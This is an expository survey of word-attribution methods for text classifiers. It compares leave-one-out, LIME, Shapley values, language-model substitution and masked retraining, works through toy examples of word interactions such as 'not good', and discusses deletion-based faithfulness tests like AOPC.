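# Explaining text classifiers by word importance: perturbation, gradient, attention and information-bottleneck methods compared

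## Word scores, the four families and what it means for words to interact

A text classifier is a program that assigns a passage one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and inspecting those parameters does not reveal the reason for a decision. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain one decision at a time by producing an attribution, which is a list of scores for how much each word in the passage mattered.

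Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation. They trace much of the disagreement to mathematical choices that users rarely see. Some of those choices become apparent only when the effect of one word depends on another, as the effect of "good" depends on "not".

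### From tokens to a class score

The classifier first splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of numbers that it learned during training. The vector has 768 numbers in the standard version of BERT, a Google language model used in many experiments on this subject.

*Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction* (Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras, 2021) describes how transformers such as BERT process text. Each token starts as a vector that combines its identity with its position and contains no information about the neighbouring words. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in standard BERT. Each layer uses attention to update every token's vector with information from the other tokens. Attention is a weighted average whose weights the model computes afresh for each text. After a few layers,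 the vector that began as "good" can also contain some information about the "not" in front of it.

At the top of the stack, a small network takes a single vector, usually that of a special token at the start of the text, and computes one number per label, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The term "class score" covers both logits and probabilities, but the choice between them matters, as the arithmetic below shows.

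Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, illustrate a classifier's output with three sentences from film reviews. The classifier correctly rates "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" as positive, with probability 0.91, and "we never feel anything for these characters" as negative, with probability 0.95. But it gives "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", which is labeled negative, only a 0.18 probability of being negative. To fix that error, it would help to know whether "handsome" outweighed "unfulfilling" or the classifier missed the contrast that "but" signals.

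### What an attribution claims

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a text of n tokens and returns n numbers, one for each token. Software usually shows these numbers as a heat-map, with stronger colour behind higher-scoring words. The explanation is local, meaning that it applies to one prediction on one text and may not hold for another. It also describes the classifier, not the language. A high score for "Tuesday" in a film review would mean that the classifier relies on that word, even if it has no good reason to.

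Most methods measure importance against a baseline, an input that stands for a word's absence. A black square is an obvious candidate for an image, but text has no equally obvious blank. A method can replace a word's embedding with a vector of zeros, or replace the word with a padding token (filler that evens out text lengths) or the mask token used to hide words in BERT's training. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses the mask token where possible. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that supports neither masks nor padding, it uses the end-of-sequence token instead. Scores therefore depend on the baseline, and two methods with different baselines may disagree even if both compute their scores correctly.

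*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two ways one explanation can be better than another, which earlier work had often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. In the paper's example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real reasons. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with none.

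Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, since a sensible-looking heat-map would signal a correct answer, even though none of its scores would reflect anything the classifier did. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails.

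*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) reports faithfulness separately from agreement with the words that human annotators marked.

Readers can misjudge a word's importance even when its score is faithful to the model. Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers 150 review sentences, with colours representing randomly assigned word scores, and asked how important a given word had been to the model. Although the colours showed the answer, word length and sentence length also affected the ratings. Showing the scores as bar charts instead removed the effect of word length.

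### The deletion test and AOPC

Nobody has a record of a neural network's true reasons, so researchers test an attribution's faithfulness indirectly. If an attribution is right about which words mattered, removing those words should change the prediction. The deletion test removes the highest-scored tokens and measures how far the probability of the originally predicted class falls. If a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being negative, and 0.40 after the three highest-scored words are removed, the drop is 0.55. A method counts as more faithful if removing its top-scored words causes a bigger drop.

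The usual summary of a deletion test is AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, define it for text as

$$\text{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i) - p(\hat{y}_i \mid \tilde{x}_i^{(k)})\,\right]$$

Here N is the number of test texts, x is a text, ŷ is the label that the classifier predicted for the full text, and x̃ is the same text without its top-scored k% of words. The label ŷ stays fixed, so the formula measures support for the original prediction even when the classifier predicts a different label for x̃.

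Other papers use the name AOPC for slightly different sums. The measure began with images. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) restate the original form, which removes image regions one after another, sums the drops over steps 0 to L and divides by L + 1. That average corresponds to an area above a falling curve. The text version at a single k is one point on the curve but kept the name. Edin and colleagues average over every removal until no word is left. The way of removing words varies too. In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report separate results for deleting words and for overwriting them with padding because, they say, the two can lead to different verdicts. AOPC figures from different papers are therefore hard to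 compare unless the papers use the same formula and removal method.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are two common variants of the deletion test. Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing a chosen set of words, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only that set, and a small drop is good. In all of these tests, part of the drop may come from the strangeness of the input, because a review with its main words missing is unlike the text the classifier was trained on.

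### Four families, by convention

It helps to sort attribution methods by the operation that produces the numbers:

- Perturbation methods remove or replace words and record how the class score changes.
- Gradient methods differentiate the class score with respect to the embeddings, to find how strongly a small change in each would move it.
- Attention methods read the weights with which the model averaged its tokens and treat a large weight as importance.
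- Information-bottleneck methods add noise to the model's internal vectors and learn how much information about each word the decision needs.

*Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) organises its related work under the same four headings. Many other papers group the methods differently. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining transformers, has only two families, perturbation and gradient. These two are closely related, since a gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimally small perturbation. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) also lists four types, but they are perturbation, gradients, surrogate models and decomposition.

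Individual methods therefore fall into different families in different papers. LIME removes random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the results. Atanasova and colleagues give it a separate class, explanation by simplification, because it produces a simpler model, but it could also be called a perturbation method because it removes words from the input. Fomicheva and colleagues count the information bottleneck as perturbation, which is reasonable because it adds noise, a form of perturbation. Attention is the hardest to place. Edin and colleagues list it as specific to transformers, while Madsen and colleagues treat it as intrinsic, a part of the model that happens to be readable, and so exclude it from the methods that explain a model after training.

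None of these groupings is wrong, and the labels matter little. The division into four families is useful because it separates four different operations, and the meaning of a score depends on the operation that produced it.

### When one word changes the effect of another

In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) gave two classifiers the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, labelled it positive with 98.2% confidence. A convolutional network, an older design that reads short runs of neighbouring words, labelled it negative with 97.6% confidence. The labels differ because the two classifiers treat the combination of "not" and "bad" differently.

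To put a number on this, take two words, hold the rest of the text fixed, and write f for the class score. There are four possible inputs: both words present, only one of them, only the other, or neither. The interaction of the two words is

$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{second only}) + f(\text{neither})$$

The interaction is the difference between two effects of adding the first word: its effect when the second word is present, f(both) − f(second only), and its effect when the second is missing, f(first only) − f(neither). If the interaction is zero, the first word has the same effect in either case, and the two words' separate effects add up. Swapping the two words in the formula gives the same value, so the interaction belongs to the pair. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) motivates the formula by analogy with a mixed second derivative, with whole words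 in place of tiny steps.

In a longer text, the interaction value can change with whatever else is present, so Chen and colleagues compute the four-term difference with neighbouring phrases in and out of the text and take a weighted average. The value also depends on which class score f is, such as a logit or a probability. Suppose each of two words adds exactly 1 to the logit of a two-label classifier that starts at 0. The interaction in logits is zero. The probabilities are 0.50 with neither word, 0.73 with one and 0.88 with both, which gives an interaction of about −0.08. This interaction is negative because the probability scale flattens out near 1, so the second word adds less than the first.

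Four small rules illustrate the possibilities. Each rule's output depends on only two words and is a logit, with positive numbers favouring the label "positive". A variable is 1 if its word is present and 0 if not. In the first three rules, a stands for the first word and b for the second; in the last, n stands for "not" and g for "good".

| Rule | Example phrase | Class score | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
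|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | "funny, moving" | a + b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both needed | "must see" | 2ab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Either suffices | "superb, brilliant" | 2(a + b − ab) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Negation | "not good" | 2g − 4ng | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −4 |

Under the sum rule, each compliment adds its own point. "Must see" is praise, but neither word is praise alone, so the whole effect of 2 comes from the combination. With "superb, brilliant", either word alone has the full effect of 2 and the other adds nothing. The interaction is therefore 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, which is negative because the pair has less effect than the two words' separate effects added together. In the negation rule, "not" has no effect by itself and "good" has an effect of 2. Together they have an effect of −2, which is 4 below the sum of their separate effects.

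Trained classifiers show similar patterns. Janizek and colleagues found that when several negative adjectives describe the same noun, DistilBERT gives each further adjective less weight. This is the "either suffices" rule with its signs reversed, so the interactions are positive. They also found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", the opposite of the interaction in "not good".

### The trouble with a single list

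Heat-maps rest on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent of each other. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption but do not endorse it. The sum is the only one of the four rules that satisfies it.

When the assumption fails, tests of faithfulness can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a toy score on four features, which is 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) predicts each of these drops exactly. But removing its top two features lowers the score by 14, while removing its bottom two lowers it by 19, so comprehensiveness is higher for an attribution that ranks the bottom pair first. The bottom two features can substitute for each other, so removing only one of them has little effect. With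 the other two features present, the interaction of the bottom pair is 20 − 19 − 18 + 1 = −16. If the score were a plain sum, (12, 3, 2, 1) would do best on every measure in the proof.

Interactions also limit how well any list of word scores can do in a deletion test. Edin and colleagues compare two toy models with four features, both of which output 1 when every feature is present. The "or" model adds 0.7 if feature 1 or 2 is present and 0.3 if feature 3 or 4 is present. The "and" model uses the same weights but requires both features in each pair. In the "or" model, the first removal never lowers the output, because the other feature in the pair is still present, and the best possible ordering reaches an AOPC of 0.6. In the "and" model, the first removal can lower the output by 0.7, and the best ordering reaches 0.925. Neither figure depends on an explanation method. The highest achievable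 AOPC also varies between trained classifiers. On one dataset it averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so an AOPC of 0.25 could be close to perfect for the first model but rather poor for the second.

Once f(neither) is known, describing a two-word rule takes three more numbers: the effect of each word alone and their interaction. An attribution gives only two, one score per word. A method can ignore the interaction, assign it to one of the words or divide it between them, but the reader cannot tell which from the scores. The problem grows with length, since a twenty-word text has 190 pairs of words but only twenty scores.

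The sum, "both needed" and "either suffices" rules all output 0 when neither word is present and 2 when both are, and the two words are interchangeable in each rule. Any method that divides the total of 2 between the words and treats interchangeable words alike must therefore give each word a score of 1 under all three rules. Yet deleting one word lowers the output by 1 under the sum, by 2 under "both needed" and by 0 under "either suffices". Negation causes a different problem. "Good" raises the output by 2 on its own and lowers it by 2 after "not", but the list gives it only one score.

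## Perturbation: leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values

Perturbation methods need only a classifier's output, so the same code works on a neural network, a decision tree or a commercial model that outsiders can query but not inspect. The methods differ in which sets of words they hide and in how they combine the resulting changes in the class score.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest method hides one word at a time. If x is the text and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the same text without word i, the score of word i is

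$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Leave-one-out calls the classifier n + 1 times for a text of n words, once for the full text and once for each copy with one word removed, so a 20-word review takes 21 calls.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied this idea to film-review classifiers, with a relative change in place of a plain difference. Let S be the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, so that S is close to 0 when the classifier is confident and right. The importance of a word is

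$$R = \frac{S_{\text{without}} - S_{\text{with}}}{S_{\text{with}}}$$

averaged over the test sentences that contain it. (The printed formula has the numerator the other way round, but the scores in the paper's tables follow this order.) The division inflates scores wherever the classifier started out confident. Halving a probability of 0.99 gives a score of 69, while halving a probability of 0.60 gives 1.4. That is worth remembering when reading the paper's ranking, in which "masterpiece" scores 104 and "dreadful" 44 for a network that reads each sentence in both directions.

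The negative scores are more informative because they mark words whose removal improves the prediction. "Skip" scores −0.83 in the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", and "revelatory" scores −0.90 in the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Li and colleagues sort such errors into a few patterns, including sentiment words whose context reverses their meaning and sentences that concede a point before rejecting the film. In nearly all of them, the effect of one word depends on others.

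Leave-one-out measures each word in a single context, the otherwise complete text. For a two-word text, this means that

$$s_{\text{first}} = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{second only}) = \big[f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{neither})\big] + I$$

where I is the interaction. Each word receives its effect alone plus the whole interaction, so the two scores together count the interaction twice. Under the "both needed" rule, removing either word lowers the output from 2 to 0, and the scores are (2, 2). Under "either suffices", removing one word changes nothing, and the scores are (0, 0). For "not good", removing "not" raises the output from −2 to 2 and removing "good" raises it from −2 to 0, so the scores are (−4, −2). Only the sum rule gives scores that add up to the output, (1, 1).

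The zeros are the more serious defect in practice. A glowing review may contain ten compliments, any one of which would be enough for the classifier to label it positive. Leave-one-out then scores every compliment near zero, so the predictions with the most evidence can get a blank heat-map.

### LIME

One remedy is to hide many words at once, in many combinations. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, does this and then summarises the results with a linear model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for any kind of classifier. For text it works as follows:

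1. Draw a random mask, a list of 0s and 1s that marks each distinct word as hidden or kept.
2. Delete the hidden words and run the classifier on what remains.
3. Give the shortened text a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
4. After N such samples, fit a linear model that predicts the class score from the masks.

The coefficients of the linear model are the word scores. In symbols, LIME chooses an intercept $w_0$ and coefficients $w_i$ to minimise

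$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \pi_k \Big( f(x_k) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_{k,i} \Big)^2$$

where $x_k$ is the k-th shortened text, $z_{k,i}$ is 1 if it still contains word i, and $\pi_k$ is its weight. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the explanation to K words, which they select before the final fit.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out the defaults of the text software. It first draws the number of words to delete, with every number from 1 to the length of the vocabulary of the text equally likely, and then picks that many words at random. Deleting a word removes all its occurrences, so two uses of "not" in one review share a single score. If t is the fraction of distinct words deleted, the weight is

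$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

With the default bandwidth ν of 0.25, a text missing a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, one missing half has a weight of 0.50, and an empty text has a weight of 0.0003. The default number of samples is 5,000, regardless of the text's length. For a 20-word review, that means more than 200 times as many model evaluations as leave-one-out.

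Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's top words for one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a shortcut that would fail on posts from anywhere else. A linear summary suits a one-word shortcut like this better than one that needs two words together, and a later section tests LIME on two-word shortcuts.

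### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

LIME's weights are a matter of choice, and different choices give different scores. Shapley values start instead from properties that a fair division should have. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players, and here the players are words and the winnings are the class score. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time, in some order, and noting how much the class score changes at each step. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

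$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

F is the set of all n words, S runs over every subset of F that does not contain word i, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the n words in which exactly the words in S come before i.

The words in "not good" can be added in two orders. If "not" comes first, it changes the output by 0, and "good" then changes it by −2. If "good" comes first, it changes the output by 2, and "not" then changes it by −4. Averaging over both orders gives Shapley values of −2 for "not" and 0 for "good". These sum to −2, the output for the full text. Shapley values always sum to the full output when the empty text scores 0.

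Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, prove that Shapley values are the only linear word scores with three properties. First, the scores plus the output for the empty text equal the output for the full text. Second, absent words score zero. Third, if the classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score does not fall. Leave-one-out lacks the first property. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, show this with a function of two features that outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Each feature gets a leave-one-out score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 instead of 1.

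The price of these guarantees is the number of subsets. An exact calculation needs $2^n$ calls, which is 1,024 for ten words and more than a million for twenty. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP reduces the cost by turning the problem into a regression like LIME's. They show that the fit returns Shapley values exactly if a mask that keeps m of the n words has the weight

$$\pi(m) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{m}\, m\,(n-m)}$$

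For a 20-word text, a mask that keeps one word or nineteen has a weight of 0.05, while each of the 184,756 masks that keep ten words has a weight of about one millionth. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full text, which forces the linear model to match the classifier exactly at those two points. For "not good", the two scores must therefore sum to −2. Under that constraint, the closest fit to the outputs for the single words, 0 for "not" and 2 for "good", is again (−2, 0).

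KernelSHAP needs as many model calls as the exact formula if it includes every mask. Running it on a sample of masks takes fewer calls but gives approximate values. Lundberg and Lee also point out that LIME's own weights do not produce Shapley values, so LIME scores generally lack at least one of the three properties.

### The four rules compared

Suppose LIME fits a linear model to all four versions of a two-word text and weights them equally. The coefficient of a word is then the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For the first word this is

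$$\tfrac12\big[f(\text{first only}) + f(\text{both})\big] - \tfrac12\big[f(\text{neither}) + f(\text{second only})\big]$$

which equals the word's Shapley value. Both methods give each word its effect alone plus half the interaction.

| Rule | Output with both | Leave-one-out | Total | Shapley, and LIME with equal weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Both needed | 2 | (2, 2) | 4 | (1, 1) | 2 |
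| Either suffices | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Negation ("not", "good") | −2 | (−4, −2) | −6 | (−2, 0) | −2 |

Leave-one-out distinguishes the first three rules, but its scores are hard to use as shares of a total because they add up to zero for two redundant words and to twice the output for two jointly necessary words. Shapley values and the LIME fit divide the total and give interchangeable words equal shares, so they cannot distinguish those three rules.

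The word "good" scores 0 because its opposite effects with and without "not" cancel in the average. A word that the classifier ignores also scores 0, so a heat-map would leave both uncoloured.

The interaction can be recovered from these calculations, even though the reported scores omit it. The leave-one-out score minus the Shapley value is half the interaction. This difference is 1 for "both needed", −1 for "either suffices" and −2 for "not good". LIME's linear fit also reflects the interaction, because the fitted value misses the true output by a quarter of it at each of the four points. The misfit is therefore 0 under the sum rule, 0.5 for "both needed" and "either suffices", and 1 under negation. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of how well the linear model fits, and these cases are a good reason to do so. In a longer text, such differences mix the interactions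 of many pairs, and separating them takes a score for each pair, such as the Shapley interaction index.

### What LIME recovers on simple text models

The equally weighted fit is a simplification. In the sampling that Mardaoui and Garreau describe, every sample loses at least one word, so a two-word text yields three of the four versions, without the full text. A linear model fits these three points exactly, and its coefficients are the effect of each word on its own, so "Must see" would score (0, 0).

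LIME behaves differently on longer texts, and Mardaoui and Garreau's analysis lets us describe how. They prove that with enough samples LIME's coefficients settle around fixed values, and they derive a formula for those values. The number of samples the proof requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words in the text, and they concede that it can be unreasonably large. In their experiments, though, the default 5,000 samples gave coefficients close to the predicted values on reviews of about 30 distinct words.

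Consider a classifier that outputs 1 if p particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. For a long text and a very large bandwidth, their formula gives each of those words a coefficient of about

$$\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

and every other word a coefficient near zero. That is 1 for a single word, 0.5 for each of two and 0.3 for each of three. The explanation of a sum of two models is also the sum of their explanations, so these building blocks cover all four rules. "Both needed" is twice a two-word block and gives (1, 1). Negation is twice the block for "good" minus four times the block for the pair, which gives −2 for "not" and 2 − 2 = 0 for "good". In a long text, then, LIME's actual sampling leads to the same numbers as the simplified fit, provided the bandwidth is large.

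LIME's limiting formula no longer agrees with Shapley values when there are three words. Mardaoui and Garreau give the example of a small decision tree for restaurant reviews that outputs 1 if the text contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". The limiting formula gives about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other words, which adds up to 1.1 although the output is 1. The Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Both lists rank the words reasonably, but neither shows that "about" has no effect without "everything".

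They also study linear models that work on TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the text and rare elsewhere. LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the word's weight in the model and its TF-IDF value. The factor exceeds 1 because the software rescales each text's vector of TF-IDF values to a fixed length, so deleting some words raises the values of those that remain. The factor is the same for every word, so LIME still ranks the words correctly.

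Mardaoui and Garreau call these results satisfying, and they are for identifying which words a simple rule uses. But the sign of a word's score can depend on the bandwidth. In one of their experiments, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. A user who sees only the default heat-map has no warning of this dependence.

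### Texts the classifier has never seen

All three methods compute their scores from the classifier's outputs for texts with words missing, so the strange inputs that cause problems for deletion tests also affect the scores themselves. Deleting "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece" leaves "It's a", and a LIME sample may keep three scattered words out of thirty.

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, describe how the ungrammatical text left by deletion could distort scores. Suppose a classifier labels ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting almost any word from a positive review would then cause a large drop in the predicted class's probability, while deleting words from a negative review would cause none. The scores would mostly reflect the classifier's response to broken grammar rather than to sentiment.

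Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that removing words causes trouble when it produces inputs unlike any in the data. People expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from data, but on such inputs the output depends heavily on things such as the random numbers that initialised the network. They think this is a better argument than the usual objection, which is that nobody can tell whether a drop comes from the missing information or from the strangeness of the input. They reply that for a given trained classifier there is no ambiguity, since removing the words did cause the drop.

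Their example is a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain its output for "excellent", a perturbation method replaces the word with the mask token and compares the two outputs. But the mask token never appeared in the classifier's training data, so the data didn't determine the output for it. If the classifier is trained again from a different random start, the importance score of "excellent" may change, even though both classifiers learned the same dictionary.

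Hase and colleagues measured how much the method of removal matters. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, on two datasets. One was SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and the other was SNLI, in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random in five ways:

- delete the tokens and close the gap;
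- replace each with the mask token;
- replace each embedding with zeros;
- block the attention layers from reading the tokens, without changing the positions of the rest;
- average the output over substitutes that a language model proposes.

The measure was the loss of accuracy. The choice of tokens to remove did not depend on the method, so the paper attributes differences between methods to how unnatural the resulting inputs were.

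Mask tokens and blocked attention reduced accuracy the least. With BERT on film reviews, zero embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than mask tokens did. With RoBERTa on the same reviews, deletion lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than blocked attention did. So the choice of baseline, which many users leave to the software, can change the classifier's predictions considerably.

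Language-model substitutes did worst, regularly by more than 10 points, but the comparison is not quite fair. *Supplement to “The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods”* reports that the other four methods took a majority vote over ten random removals per text, while the substitutes, which need more computation, had only one. Substitutes also add new content. If a language model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "dull" and the label changes, the classifier has responded correctly to a different sentence.

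### Filling the gap with a language model

The case for substitutes is that they keep the text natural. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, replace a word with every word that could plausibly stand in its place and average the results:

$$p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{v} p(y \mid x \text{ with } v \text{ at position } i)\; p_{\text{LM}}(v \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

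The first factor comes from the classifier. The second is BERT's estimate of how likely the word v is in that position, given the rest of the sentence. The score is the difference in log-odds between the original text and this average.

In their example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the probability to 0.890, which makes the comma look important in log-odds. Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977 and with "not" 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a low probability there, so that replacement gets little weight. Over 500 explanations, words that human annotators had marked as neutral had an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with padding.

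Kim and colleagues also report better results in a deletion test, with an area under the probability curve of 0.497 against 0.528 (lower is better). This test replaced the top-scored words with samples from BERT, which is also how their method computes its scores. The test was therefore likely to favour their method, which makes the neutral-word result stronger evidence.

The full sum needs a classifier call at every position for each of the more than 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary. To reduce the computation, Kim and colleagues skip substitutes with a probability below 0.00001. Harbecke and Alt, who proposed nearly the same method earlier that year, draw 100 substitutes per word.

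One of Harbecke and Alt's examples shows the difference between deletion, which measures the effect of removing a word, and substitution, which measures the effect of replacing it. RoBERTa correctly labels "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. Deleting "forced" hardly affects the prediction, because "condescending" is enough to make the review negative. BERT's proposed substitutes for "forced" include "warm", "beautiful" and "wonderful", and any of these switches RoBERTa's prediction to positive. "Forced" therefore gets a low score from deletion and a high one from substitution, and both scores are correct.

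The correlation between substitution and deletion scores averaged 0.60, 0.52 and 0.25 on three tasks. The lowest figure came from the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where deleting a word often changes the correct answer. Harbecke and Alt take the low correlations as a sign that their method adds something. The correlations show that the scores differ, but not which are more faithful.

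Substitution has its own weakness, which is that it underrates words that are easy to predict from their context. If the language model returns the original word with probability q, and the score is a difference in probabilities as in Harbecke and Alt's version, the score equals 1 − q times the average effect of all the other substitutes. When q is 95%, the score is only a twentieth of that average. In "a must ___ film", a good language model will nearly always propose "see", so "see" scores close to zero even if the classifier relies on the phrase. The method therefore gives low scores to words in fixed phrases, where words act together. *Double Trouble* (2021) also argues against explaining classifiers with a masked language model's substitutes.

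To compute Shapley values, Lundberg and Lee define the output for a partial text as the expected output given the words that remain. Kim and colleagues compute the same average for one missing word. Replacing all missing words with a fixed baseline is a shortcut that Lundberg and Lee justify only for independent inputs and a linear model. These assumptions fail for a text classifier with interactions, because words in a sentence depend on each other and interactions make the model nonlinear.

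### Training on masked text

The other approach keeps the fragments unchanged and changes how the classifier is trained. For every text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Because the classifier has then trained on texts with missing words, its output for a fragment estimates how likely each label is given only the words that remain.

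The retrained classifiers were up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only about 0.7 points on average over six datasets. On SNLI, for example, it fell from 85.84% to 85.08%.

Retraining also changed the results of deletion tests. Hase and colleagues ran a random search, limited to 1,000 classifier calls, for the few words that best preserve a prediction. On SNLI, the best words left the predicted class 1.5 points more probable than the complete text did with the standard classifier, but 15.4 points less probable with the retrained one. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the largest drop in probability that the search found by removing words shrank from 55.8 to 31.6 points after retraining. The comparison is not exact because retraining produces a different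 network, but it suggests that a standard classifier's extreme reactions to fragments account for much of what deletion tests usually measure.

The same experiments compared LIME with random search on an equal budget. Random search found better words to keep in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. LIME did better at finding words to remove, beating random search on three of five datasets with standard classifiers and four of five with retrained ones. Only a local search that repeatedly swaps one kept word for one hidden word consistently beat random search. Searches have an advantage here because they optimise the quantity that the test measures. But they also evaluate whole sets of words, while LIME scores each word separately and then takes the top few. If two words are redundant, a set needs only one of them, but their separate scores don't show this.

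*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) develops the retraining idea under the name "masked fine-tuning". It notes that BERT-type models usually learn with 12% or 15% of tokens masked, whereas deletion tests mask up to 100%. Ordinary training on a classification task may also erase what the model learned about the mask token. The paper adds a statistical check that masked texts resemble the retrained model's training data before measuring faithfulness on them.

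Retraining is the more thorough of the two solutions, but it requires control over the training. It therefore cannot be used to explain a classifier that someone else has deployed, which is otherwise the case where perturbation methods are most suitable.

### Scores for large language models

Large language models have revived interest in these methods, since many users can access such models only by sending text and reading the reply. The first obstacle is that a perturbation score needs a number, but the reply is text. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compare several ways to get one. If the model's probabilities are available, they use the average log-probability of the original reply. When that reply is a single token naming a label, this is the usual class score of a text classifier. If only text is available, they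 measure the similarity between the original reply and the reply to the shortened prompt.

The second obstacle is the amount of computation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues score large units such as sentences first, then divide only the highest-scoring ones into phrases and words. Their version of LIME uses five or ten samples per unit instead of thousands, and hides only a few units at a time so that the prompts stay close to the original. They report more faithful explanations than the alternatives they tested, including the models' own accounts of which passages mattered. However, if the first step uses leave-one-out and two sentences each contain the answer, both score about zero and the method examines neither further.

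Naudot and colleagues examine what happens to Shapley values when a model gives different replies to the same prompt. In the Shapley formula, the output for most sets of words appears several times with opposite signs. These terms cancel only if the output is the same each time, so with random replies the scores no longer sum to the output. Storing the first reply for each set and reusing it restores the sum and reduces the calls for ten features from about 10,000 to 1,024. But the user then sees an explanation of one random draw, which looks more certain than the model is.

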